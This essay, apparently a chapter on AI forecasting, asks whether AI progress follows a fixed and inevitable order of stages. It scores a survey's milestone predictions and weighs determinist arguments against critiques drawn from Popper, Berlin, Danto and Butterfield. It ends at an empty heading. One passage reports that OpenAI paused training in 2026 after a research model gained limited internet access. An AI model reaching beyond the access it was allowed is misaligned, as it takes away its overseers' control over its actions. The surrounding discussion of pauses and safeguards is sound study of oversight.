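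Part of the milestone order that surveyed AI researchers expect is impossible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) charts milestones by expected date, and places AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers before AI that can replace surgeons or AI researchers. But those jobs consist of tasks, so an AI that could do every task could do the jobs too. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think about occupations differently from tasks, for example by imagining more physical work. A forecaster who copied this order would predict that AI will automate AI research only after it has automated everything else, which is the opposite of what *AI 2027* predicts.

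#### Eight milestones

Eight of the 39 tasks make a reasonable test of the predicted order. AI couldn't do any of them when the survey took place, and there was at least some evidence about each by December 2026. They include coding, mathematics, writing and physical work.

Five of the milestones have dates. By early 2025, people were using coding agents to turn written specifications into working websites that accept payments, though no single test establishes the date. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. The top human score was 90. The best candidates for the two research milestones in mathematics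 are the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 and the 706 results in October.

The other three seem not to have happened yet. No robot has wired a new house from start to finish on its own. In May 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* still listed laundry-folding robots for consumers and AI-written books on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list as future events. That listing is weak evidence, since a lab might be able to do something long before anyone can buy it.

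| Milestone | Predicted rank | Date reached | Actual rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 1 | Early 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2 | Open | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 3 | Open | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 4 | November 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 5 | August 2025 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
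| Wire a new house | 6 | Open | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 7 | October 2026 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 8 | September 2026 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The open milestones will take the last three places in some unknown order, so each gets the average of 6, 7 and 8. The squared differences add up to 72, and Spearman's rank correlation is:

1 − (6 × 72) ÷ (8 × 63) = 1 − 432 ÷ 504 ≈ 0.14

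This formula is slightly inaccurate when milestones tie, and the full calculation gives 0.12. By either calculation, the predicted order was hardly better than a random one.

The researchers predicted the order much better within coding and mathematics. For the five milestones in those fields, the predicted order differs from the actual one by only two swaps of neighbours. AI patched security flaws before it matched the best Putnam contestants, and it solved a long-standing problem before it was routinely proving publishable theorems, but the researchers had predicted the reverse in both cases. The correlation between the two orders is 0.8, and only 8 of the 120 possible orders would have done as well or better. This fits the evidence from language models, whose learning order resembles the human one more closely within mathematics than across subjects.

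The experts misjudged the order of milestones when they compared different kinds of work. They expected AI to fold laundry and write a bestseller before it matched the best Putnam contestants, and to wire a house before it proved publishable theorems. Moravec's paradox might have led them to expect the physical tasks to take longer. Similarly, when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that AI could fully automate, the most common kind of answer, given by 91 people, was a job in computing or mathematics.

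#### How much depends on the choice of milestones

Eight milestones are very few, and choosing others could change the result completely. Suppose the test also included writing simple Python code and writing a good high-school history essay. The survey put these first and second, and AI could do both before it took place. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared an earlier edition of the survey with events, dates the essays to the year ChatGPT came out. Both tasks would have the same predicted and actual ranks, so the squared differences would still add up to 72. But with ten milestones the correlation would be:

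1 − (6 × 72) ÷ (10 × 99) ≈ 0.56

Grace and colleagues kept old tasks in the survey, whether or not AI could already do them, so that they could compare answers over time. That is sensible for tracking opinion, but anyone who uses the whole list to score the experts should remove the tasks AI could already do. Counting two such tasks as successful predictions would make the experts look much better at forecasting.

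Changing the status of one task can matter as much. If some lab could already fold laundry at a shop worker's speed in early 2026, the correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.45. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if a lab could do it within a year of trying, even if none has, so the lack of a demonstration may only mean that nobody has tried.

The experts expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of the computer game Angry Birds before almost anything else on the list, but Asterisk reported in 2023 that AI still hadn't done so. The game may be surprisingly hard for AI, or the leading labs may have had little interest in it. The test above leaves this milestone out, which probably makes the experts look more accurate than they were if the game is hard, but makes little difference to the test's fairness if labs have ignored it.

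The correlation also depends on how the milestones are interpreted. A payment website must be "secure", but the survey doesn't specify against what. If AI reached that standard only at the end of 2025, after the Putnam result, the correlation would fall to about zero.

The question labelled "Millennium Prize" asks about long-standing mathematical problems and gives the Millennium Prize problems only as examples, so the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, might qualify. That would move the date from September to May 2026 without changing the ranks. But the AI must also solve the problem "without more input from humans", and the Riemann proof does not meet this condition. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together,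 and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Whether the Navier–Stokes solution meets the condition depends on how much OpenAI's mathematicians steered their models. A judge who rejected every candidate would mark the milestone as open, and the correlation would be about 0.36. The same judge might also reject the 706 results, because the question about publishable theorems requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

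The data can't support much more than two conclusions, which hold under each of these changes: the experts aren't good at ordering the whole list, and the order within coding and mathematics doesn't look random.

#### Right order, wrong dates

Even where the experts had the order nearly right, their dates could be off by about two decades. They gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems by 2045 and of solving a long-standing problem by 2050. Both seem to have happened in 2026, 19 and 24 years early.

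By contrast, the experts expected AI to fold laundry within ten years, so that milestone won't be late until 2033. They may still be right about the timing, although they were wrong to expect it before a Putnam win. The order was wrong because AI improved so fast at mathematics, and a forecaster who had watched only laundry would have had no warning of this.

Asking for forecasts over a shorter period didn't solve the problem. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that AI or humans would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, the year the survey gave for a problem of that kind.

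## Is the sequence inevitable?

In their survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible for AI even if no lab would choose to do it. Calling a later stage inevitable is a bolder claim, because it means the stage will come whatever people choose. A fixed order doesn't imply this, since people can stop at an earlier stage, as the river villages did when they voted to keep their wooden bridges.

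### The case for yes

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that AI will replace human workers in virtually every job and that nobody can prevent it. All three left Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded, for Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, according to Fortune. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it decides now. They compare it to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. Their argument has five steps:

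1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody can invent it before they exist.
2. Once they do exist, independent inventors soon arrive at the same invention.
3. Isolated societies also end up with the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Bans fail when a technology quickly gives its users a large advantage that they can't get in another way.
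5. AI that replaces workers will give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

One example of the second step is the modern method of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

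They illustrate the last step with two ways to clean rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think this holds for almost every job, and that companies and countries that use AI only to assist workers will therefore fall behind those that use it to replace workers.

The idea of a single technological path is much older than modern AI. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that a society can't reach the steam mill without first passing through the hand mill, or nuclear power without first passing through electricity. He thought people in any period are limited by what they know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, but an economical one needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton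 still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries also had to supply the parts, which took capital and specialised firms.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for a fixed sequence: inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead, and experts can predict in general terms what it will do decades later. The rarity of leaps supports an order, but it also makes it harder to divide technology into distinct stages. The evidence from expert prediction looks weaker after the 2023 survey, in which experts expected some mathematical milestones about two decades later than they happened.

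He also limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and warned that people who study sequences easily mistake what came earlier for a cause. His essay therefore supports a fixed order better than it supports inevitability.

The sociologist Robert Merton came closer to defending inevitability itself. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. According to the historian Brooke, one of his arguments was that scientists care so much about being first because they expect somebody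 else to make the same discovery soon. If so, when only one person made a discovery, others would usually have made it later.

The first of the five steps is the safest, but it shows only what must come before an invention. Telescopes need lenses, yet craftsmen made spectacle lenses for about three centuries before anyone built a telescope. A determinist could reply that the early lenses weren't good enough. That may be true, but if we add a missing prerequisite whenever an invention comes late, we will always find that inventions soon follow their prerequisites.

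### How often do people make the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Merton later collected 264, and the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434. But New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, points out that such lists show only that repeated discovery is possible. To find out how common it is, researchers also have to count the discoveries that only one person made.

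Counts of simultaneous discovery are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% of respondents said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. A more recent study of a database where biologists deposit protein structures before publishing them found that separate teams had worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases. US patent officials ruled on rival claims to an invention for only about 0.02% of the patents they granted.

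New Things Under the Sun uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. Suppose somebody else has a 3% chance of making the discovery in any given year. Then:

chance that nobody makes it within 20 years = (1 − 0.03)^20 ≈ 54%

With a 2% chance each year, the answer is 67%. If the chance is 10%, which might be more realistic for an important discovery, the answer drops to 12%. The 10% is an assumption, but there is good evidence that researchers crowd around promising problems. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

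Wars and political divisions provide another test because they stop scientists from reading each other's work. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed some fields very differently. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

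Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, defend Merton's conclusion with much more data. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 highly cited ones that had tended to displace earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without citing its sources. They treated papers that displaced the same earlier paper as multiple discoveries, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable because they come in multiples.

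This conclusion doesn't follow. Two papers can displace the same earlier one without making the same discovery. The researchers also began with successful papers, so they couldn't see the discoveries that nobody made. The mathematical model associated with Merton shows how many of those there could be. In it, discoverers come upon each problem independently and at random, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If each discovery that is ready to be made attracts one discoverer on average, the shares are:

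| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

A historian of this imaginary science could compile a long list of multiple discoveries, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries would never have been made. Li and colleagues found that the model doesn't fit real discoveries, because a few problems attract far more discoverers than it predicts. For a given average number of discoverers per problem, that makes the popular discoveries more likely to be made and leaves more of the others without any discoverer.

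New Things Under the Sun concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust but the details aren't. Discoveries are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. The same distinction applies within an AI forecast. Every leading AI company can see the value of automating its coding, so if one gives up, others will keep trying. But the methods that make this automation possible may depend much more on who happens to work on what.

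### Different solutions and long delays

To support their third step, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. After more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigated farms, street grids, money, a concept of zero, monarchs and tax officials. They also list the wheel among the things that different civilisations invented independently.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies that the wheel is a bad example. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built long paved roads, but none of them used carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago thinks people could still have used wheelbarrows or handcarts. Whoever is right, knowing how to make a wheel was not enough to make people use it for transport.

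Even when inventors independently arrive at the same idea, it may not be adopted. Heilbroner describes how manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England. The system did not catch on in either country because governments showed no interest or the market gave manufacturers too little incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

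The same discovery can also lead to different machines. *technological inevitability* (2008) cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who showed that the science behind electric power could have led to several designs. Some institutions could have been different too. Chicago grain merchants, for example, came to rely on grain elevators and a futures market, but other arrangements would have worked about as well.

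A determinist can accept all this and reply that societies converge in the end. The LessWrong forum post *human agency at stake*, by the user senyakk, gives the example of a submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620. Navies didn't use submarines in combat for almost two centuries, but senyakk regards such delays as accidents along a path determined by the needs of production.

Drago objects that this kind of claim can't be tested. If every missing technology might still arrive later, no amount of waiting could prove the determinist wrong. This matters in practice to AI forecasters because a two-century delay would make a forecast for the 2030s useless, even if the stage eventually came.

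### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples to the fourth step, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams provide energy at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a real competitive advantage, and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI because nothing can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

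They also cite other controls that failed. When Britain banned exports of its industrial machines in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

These examples show how hard it is to stop people from copying an existing program or drawing, but not how hard it would be to prevent a technology's invention. Preventing a new kind of AI could be easier while only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and harder once many can. A list of failed bans also has the same flaw as a list of multiple discoveries, because if people stop a technology early enough, historians may find little trace of it.

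The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both for and against inevitability. Only nine countries have them, and South Africa dismantled its own, so countries can limit the spread of a weapon that gives an enormous advantage. But restraint by most countries doesn't prevent a technology from existing, and a forecast that somebody will build superintelligence comes true if even one developer builds it.

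Drago accuses Mechanize of making its theory unfalsifiable here too, since it can say that any technology people give up offered no decisive advantage. The charge is too harsh for cloning. A cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other, so anyone could have predicted the slow payoff without knowing whether the restrictions would last. In other cases the charge is fair unless determinists specify in advance how large an advantage must be, and how quickly it must arrive, to count as decisive.

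Drago has a stronger objection about substitutes. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a competitive price. Then governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still expensive, and it got cheaper as manufacturers produced more. So whether people can do without a technology depends partly on what else they have chosen to develop.

Drago wants people to make a similar effort with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, such as narrow tools like AlphaFold and assistants that learn one person's values and knowledge. He co-founded a company that builds AI to help workers, but admits he can't guarantee this will work. It may be harder than developing renewable energy, because a solar farm only has to produce electricity as cheaply as a coal plant, while a worker with an AI assistant would have to keep up with AI that needs no worker.

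### Popper's argument against historical prophecy

Karl Popper thought that nobody could know the future of history in the way that such theories require. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is his attack on historicism, the view that history follows laws of development from which its future can be predicted. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
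2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper defended it by saying that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Someone who, in 1900, had described exactly how a transistor works would have invented it rather than predicted it. Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof. He later published what he considered one in *The Open Universe* (1982), arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

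Each new stage of AI is hard to forecast because it depends on discoveries that haven't been made yet. A forecaster can't describe in detail how an AI will do all AI research without having already solved much of the problem. Later stages are even harder to foresee if AI makes the discoveries that lead to them.

However, people can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. Terence Tao could suggest 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how the proof would go. Alpöge announced one in November 2026, so Tao's date was 24 years too late, but it was still a testable forecast about the growth of knowledge. Popper's argument works against detailed predictions of new knowledge, but less well against an estimate of the probability that a company will reach a defined milestone by a certain year.

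#### Laws and trends

Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A scientific law applies whenever its conditions are met. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure. A trend occurs over a particular period and continues only while the conditions that produced it last. A country's population may have grown for two centuries, but that growth could end within a few years if people had fewer children or moved away.

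If we have seen a process only once, it is especially hard to know whether we have found a law. Popper argued that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee that it would become a butterfly. A biologist can predict this because other caterpillars have already turned into butterflies, but forecasters have never seen another civilisation develop superintelligence.

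An invented example shows how a trend can depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. A company's yearly spending on computing doubles every year for five years, from $1 billion to $32 billion. If it kept doubling for another ten years, it would reach:

$32 billion × 2^10 ≈ $32.8 trillion

This is more than the United States produced in 2025. The company would run out of investors long before then, so the trend depended on the company raising more money each year. A forecaster who treated the doubling as a law would have no reason to check whether it could.

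Popper accepted some predictions about society, namely those which state that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Some of Marx's defenders use this distinction to answer Popper's criticism of him. According to Mises Wire, they reply that Marx pointed to tendencies and never called them inevitable.

The Mechanize argument becomes more plausible if we rewrite it in the same way. As long as several companies are competing, can pay for more computing power and face no effective limits, at least one will probably try to automate its research. This forecast is useful, and critics can argue about whether the conditions will last. But Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives "unavoidable", treating a condition that people might change as if it were fixed.

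### Choice and responsibility

Isaiah Berlin raised a different objection in his 1954 essay "Historical Inevitability". He asked whether individuals make history or vast impersonal forces govern it, according to *John Plamenatz on 'Historical Inevitability'*. Berlin argued that if such forces determined everything we did, it would make no sense to praise or blame people, because nobody could have acted differently.

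He also accused people of using inevitability as a "moral alibi". Deutscher (1955), who defended Marxism against much of the essay, accepted this criticism and acknowledged that the old German Social Democrats had often used inevitability to excuse their political inaction.

None of this refutes determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people choose. If determinism makes blame senseless, we may be wrong to blame people, and it isn't evidence against this that we would find it hard to accept. Berlin recognised this and claimed only that people don't think or talk as if determinism were true.

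Determinism doesn't make the later stages of AI inevitable. Suppose earlier causes fixed a driver's decision to brake. Her decision still prevented a crash, because the car would have crashed if she had kept going. Similarly, a determinist can believe that a government's decision will prevent superintelligence. To defend inevitability, the determinist would have to show that superintelligence would come even if governments and companies decided differently.

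Even if all choices led to full automation, people would still be responsible for how and when it came. *Water Above the Ocean*, which leans towards technological determinism, makes this point with the British Empire. Britain was too small to keep its colonies forever, but their paths to independence were very different. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, faster automation would leave people less time to prepare.

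Senyakk likewise accepts that automation is inevitable unless a catastrophe destroys humanity or sets it back to the Stone Age, but thinks people can still choose who owns the machines and who benefits. Forecasters who predict only whether a stage will come can miss these differences, which many people may care about more than the stage itself.

### A pause and a proposal

A leading AI company can choose to stop, at least briefly. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

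The pause is evidence against the crudest determinism, in which competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI gave up eleven days of its most valuable training even though its rivals were free to continue. But Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can delay a technology, and this delay was very short. OpenAI also used its safety changes to resume training rather than end it. A company that gave up a large, immediate advantage for many years would be much stronger evidence against their view.

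On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a longer-lasting form of restraint. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

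If labs adopted such an agreement and kept to it, its rules would make safeguards a prerequisite for the next stage, much as rules set prerequisites in US drug approval. The agreement could therefore fix part of the order while making it less certain that labs reach the last stage, since a lab that never found adequate safeguards would have to stop.

The labs would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with others on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

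#### When would companies keep to a limit?

An invented example shows what such an agreement would have to achieve. Two companies face the same choice of whether to pause, and the numbers measure how good the result is for the first company.

| First company's choice | Second company pauses | Second company continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

If the first company expects the second to pause, it should pause too, because pausing gives it a payoff of 4 and continuing gives it 3. If it expects the second to continue, it should continue, because continuing gives it 2 and pausing gives it 1. Neither outcome is inevitable, and for both to pause, the companies mainly need to convince each other that they will.

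If getting ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so trusting each other is no longer enough to make them pause. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 4 by both pausing. A government could change this by fining any company that continued. If the fine reduced a company's payoff by 2, continuing would be worth 3 if the other company paused and 0 if it continued, compared with 4 and 1 for pausing, so both companies would pause.

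The fourth step of the Mechanize argument is much more convincing in the second case, when going ahead alone brings a very large advantage. Even then, the companies continue because of the rules they face, and people could change those rules. Whether governments could detect violations and impose a large enough penalty in every country is a separate and harder question.

### Forecasts that change what happens

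Expectations affect the outcome in the first version of this example. If an influential forecaster convinces each company that the other will never pause, both will continue, and she will seem to have been right. She could also have made the opposite forecast come true, because both companies will pause if each expects the other to.

Merton called the first kind of forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. Wikipedia's *Robert K. Merton* lists this idea and the self-defeating prophecy among those he is best known for. In his classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail makes customers withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived.

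A forecast that AI will soon automate research could work the same way by attracting money and talented researchers. Drago thinks Mechanize calls automation inevitable partly to recruit people, and its essay does end with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs. If automation were inevitable, he argues, nobody would need to work to bring it about. This isn't quite right, because Barnett and colleagues also want to make it happen sooner. But if enough engineers join them because of the essay and they succeed, that won't show that automation would have come anyway.

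A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecaster predicts that companies will lose control of their models by 2030, governments may take the forecast seriously and impose limits that stop that from happening, which would make the forecast wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster publishes the probability that AI will automate research by a certain year. In the first case, each additional percentage point in her forecast attracts enough investment to raise the real probability by 0.6 points. In the second, each additional point prompts enough new regulation to lower the real probability by the same amount.

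| Published forecast | Real probability, if the forecast attracts investment | Real probability, if the forecast prompts regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 32% |

In both cases, 50% is the only forecast that stays accurate after she publishes it. To find it, she would have to predict how people will react to the forecast as well as how AI will develop. That is difficult even with a single forecast, and real companies and governments read many conflicting ones.

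A forecaster could instead publish two forecasts, one assuming governments impose limits and one assuming they don't. Readers could then see what difference she expects the limits to make. But only one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to check the other forecast directly.

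## Stages defined by the endpoint

A forecaster who believes governments might stop AI long before superintelligence can still describe today's models as an early stage of superintelligence. This description defines the models by something that may never exist. Philosophers call this teleology, which means explaining or defining earlier events by the end they supposedly lead to.

Teleology and inevitability are different, but they are easy to confuse because many theories of history contain both. A medical student's anatomy course is a step towards becoming a doctor, even though she may drop out. An ice cube in a warm room is bound to melt, but it doesn't have the goal of becoming a puddle. So arguments against inevitability don't settle whether a forecaster has defined her stages by their endpoint. If she has, she can't use the stages as evidence that AI is heading towards that endpoint.

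### Sentences that need hindsight

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians constantly describe events in words nobody could have used at the time. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because it depends on when the war ended. Danto called this a narrative sentence. Such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one (van den Akker, *Knowledge and Narrative*, 2025). Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, but even she could not have written this sentence in 1618.

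"The first AI winter began around 1973" is a narrative sentence about AI. A chronicler at the time could have recorded that the US defence research agency was cutting its AI funding and that the critical Lighthill report had appeared in Britain, but she couldn't have called this the first winter until there had been a second.

Historians disagree about whether this period was a winter. In a review for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson acknowledged that basic research had run into difficulties, but the promise of useful applications had kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI lab as a student in 1974, remembered "explosive growth". A history of attempts to build human-level AI could reasonably divide the decade differently from a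 history of useful software.

Historians can describe an event in terms of a later one because they know the later one happened. A forecaster who calls a new model "the last stage before superintelligence" is describing it in terms of an event that hasn't happened. In a passage quoted in *Interpretation & History*, Danto used this difference to separate historians from philosophers of history, who describe past events in terms of events that haven't happened yet.

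Danto thought that nobody could have historical knowledge of this kind in advance. One of his arguments was that people can easily make some beliefs about the future false. Suppose an analyst believes that a company will release a model in June, but the company could just as easily release it in May. Even if the company waits until June, the analyst didn't know that it would. In *Danto's Dialectic*, Haddock finds a version of this argument plausible but thinks it limits our knowledge of the future without ruling it out. A company can change its own release date much more easily than it can determine whether anyone ever builds superintelligence.

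Forecasters can also describe unfinished work without claiming to know how it ends. Haddock, discussing Danto's work on actions, points out that a person can be writing a book even if she never finishes it. Similarly, "the company is trying to automate its research" can be true today whether or not the company succeeds.

*What did Danto show?* argues that the need for hindsight isn't special to history and has little practical importance. When a population of animals splits in two, biologists can't tell for many generations whether a new species has begun, but they can still study the split. Forecasters can likewise measure what a new model does now and wait to find out what it began. They make a mistake only if they treat the later event as already known.

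### Drawing a line to the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) criticised historians who presented the past as progress towards their own day. They drew a line from Martin Luther through generations of whigs, the English party they admired, to modern liberty. This let them sort people into those who had helped progress and those who had obstructed it. Butterfield called the line a "mental trick" that careless historians come to mistake for a chain of causes. In his view, the modern world came out of the clash between Protestants and Catholics, often in a form neither side had wanted.

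The same temptation arises in the history of AI, as in the sentence "In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert held back the technology behind ChatGPT." That year they published a book proving that simple neural networks had certain limits, and funding for neural networks soon dried up. ChatGPT runs on a neural network, so they now look like obstacles to progress. Yet in 1967 Minsky had written that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. He disagreed with the neural network researchers about which method would work. If another method replaces neural networks in the 2030s, historians may decide that Minsky and Papert were ahead of their time.

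Butterfield thought this habit was most tempting when historians had to shorten the story, because it gave them an excuse to leave things out. A short history of AI that ends with ChatGPT has little room for the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow problems. By 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure computer orders. Leaving out such programs because they didn't lead to ChatGPT makes the path to it look much straighter than it was. A forecaster who learns from that history may expect too few dead ends in future.

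But every historian has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* points out that any history depends partly on what interests us, and that this doesn't make our judgements about the past less objective. Butterfield himself thought assumptions were harmless as long as historians knew they were making them. The mistake is to arrange the evidence around an assumption and then present the arrangement as a discovery. A list of events chosen because they seem to lead to superintelligence can be useful, but it doesn't show that AI will reach superintelligence.

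### The metaphor of growth

Nisbet (1969), in *Social Change and History*, traced a particular kind of teleology through about 2,500 years of Western thought. People have long described societies as if they were plants or animals, with a childhood, a maturity and an old age. Nisbet argued that this metaphor brings several assumptions with it:

- the change comes from within;
- it has a direction, builds on itself and can't be reversed;
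- each stage produces the next; and
- the whole process has a purpose.

Nisbet wrote that no one has ever watched a civilisation grow in this sense, and that what we see are wars, migrations, inventions and changes of government, along with many things that stay the same. He considered metaphors indispensable even in science, but objected to drawing literal conclusions from them. *Dilemmas of development discourse* (Nederveen Pieterse, 1991) includes "necessary" in its summary of Nisbet's list, so a writer who starts with a metaphor of growth can move from saying that change has a goal to saying that it is inevitable, without arguing for the inevitability.

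We can say that AI was in its infancy in 1956 only because we know the field kept developing. If everyone had abandoned it in 1974, historians might describe the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, as the high point of a short-lived fad. The infancy metaphor also implies that AI develops from within, which directs attention away from outside causes. For example, neural networks became much more powerful in the 2010s partly because chip companies had spent years making faster graphics processors for video games.

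Nisbet may have exaggerated the metaphor's influence. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in 1970 that Aristotle explained political change by envy, economic rivalry and foreign interference, and didn't treat one constitution as growing inevitably into another. The reviewer also noted that an irreversible process isn't necessarily inevitable. Burning a letter, for example, can't be undone, but nobody has to do it. A writer with a mistaken theory of where history is going can still be a good observer of the present, as the reviewer thought Marx was. Finding a growth metaphor in an AI forecast therefore doesn't refute the forecast. It's better to remove the metaphor and see how much of the argument remains.

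#### Good's lizard

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good used evolution to work out how people might build a very intelligent machine. Muehlhauser quotes the passage. Evolution took billions of years to arrive at the human baby, Good wrote, but our ancestors had been human for only about the last million. The main problem was therefore to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would cost many times more, and one like the baby Isaac Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, which would lead to an explosion of scientific progress. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost:

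10^8.7 ≈ $500 million

His margin of error was a factor of ten in either direction, so the cost could have been anywhere from about $50 million to $5 billion.

Without the comparison to evolution, there is little reason to expect a lizard stage. Good assumed that the steps that took evolution longest would also be hardest for engineers, and that engineers would go through them in the same order, but engineers did not follow that order. The model that scored below six-year-olds on the BabyVision puzzles could already answer most college-level questions with pictures.

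The final step doesn't depend on the metaphor. If each machine can design a better one, progress might speed up whether or not the first machine resembled a baby. Good had made this argument in 1959 without mentioning any animals. The argument has outlasted his forecasts, which became more distant over time. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 16 years, but by 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away.

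#### Amodei's adolescence

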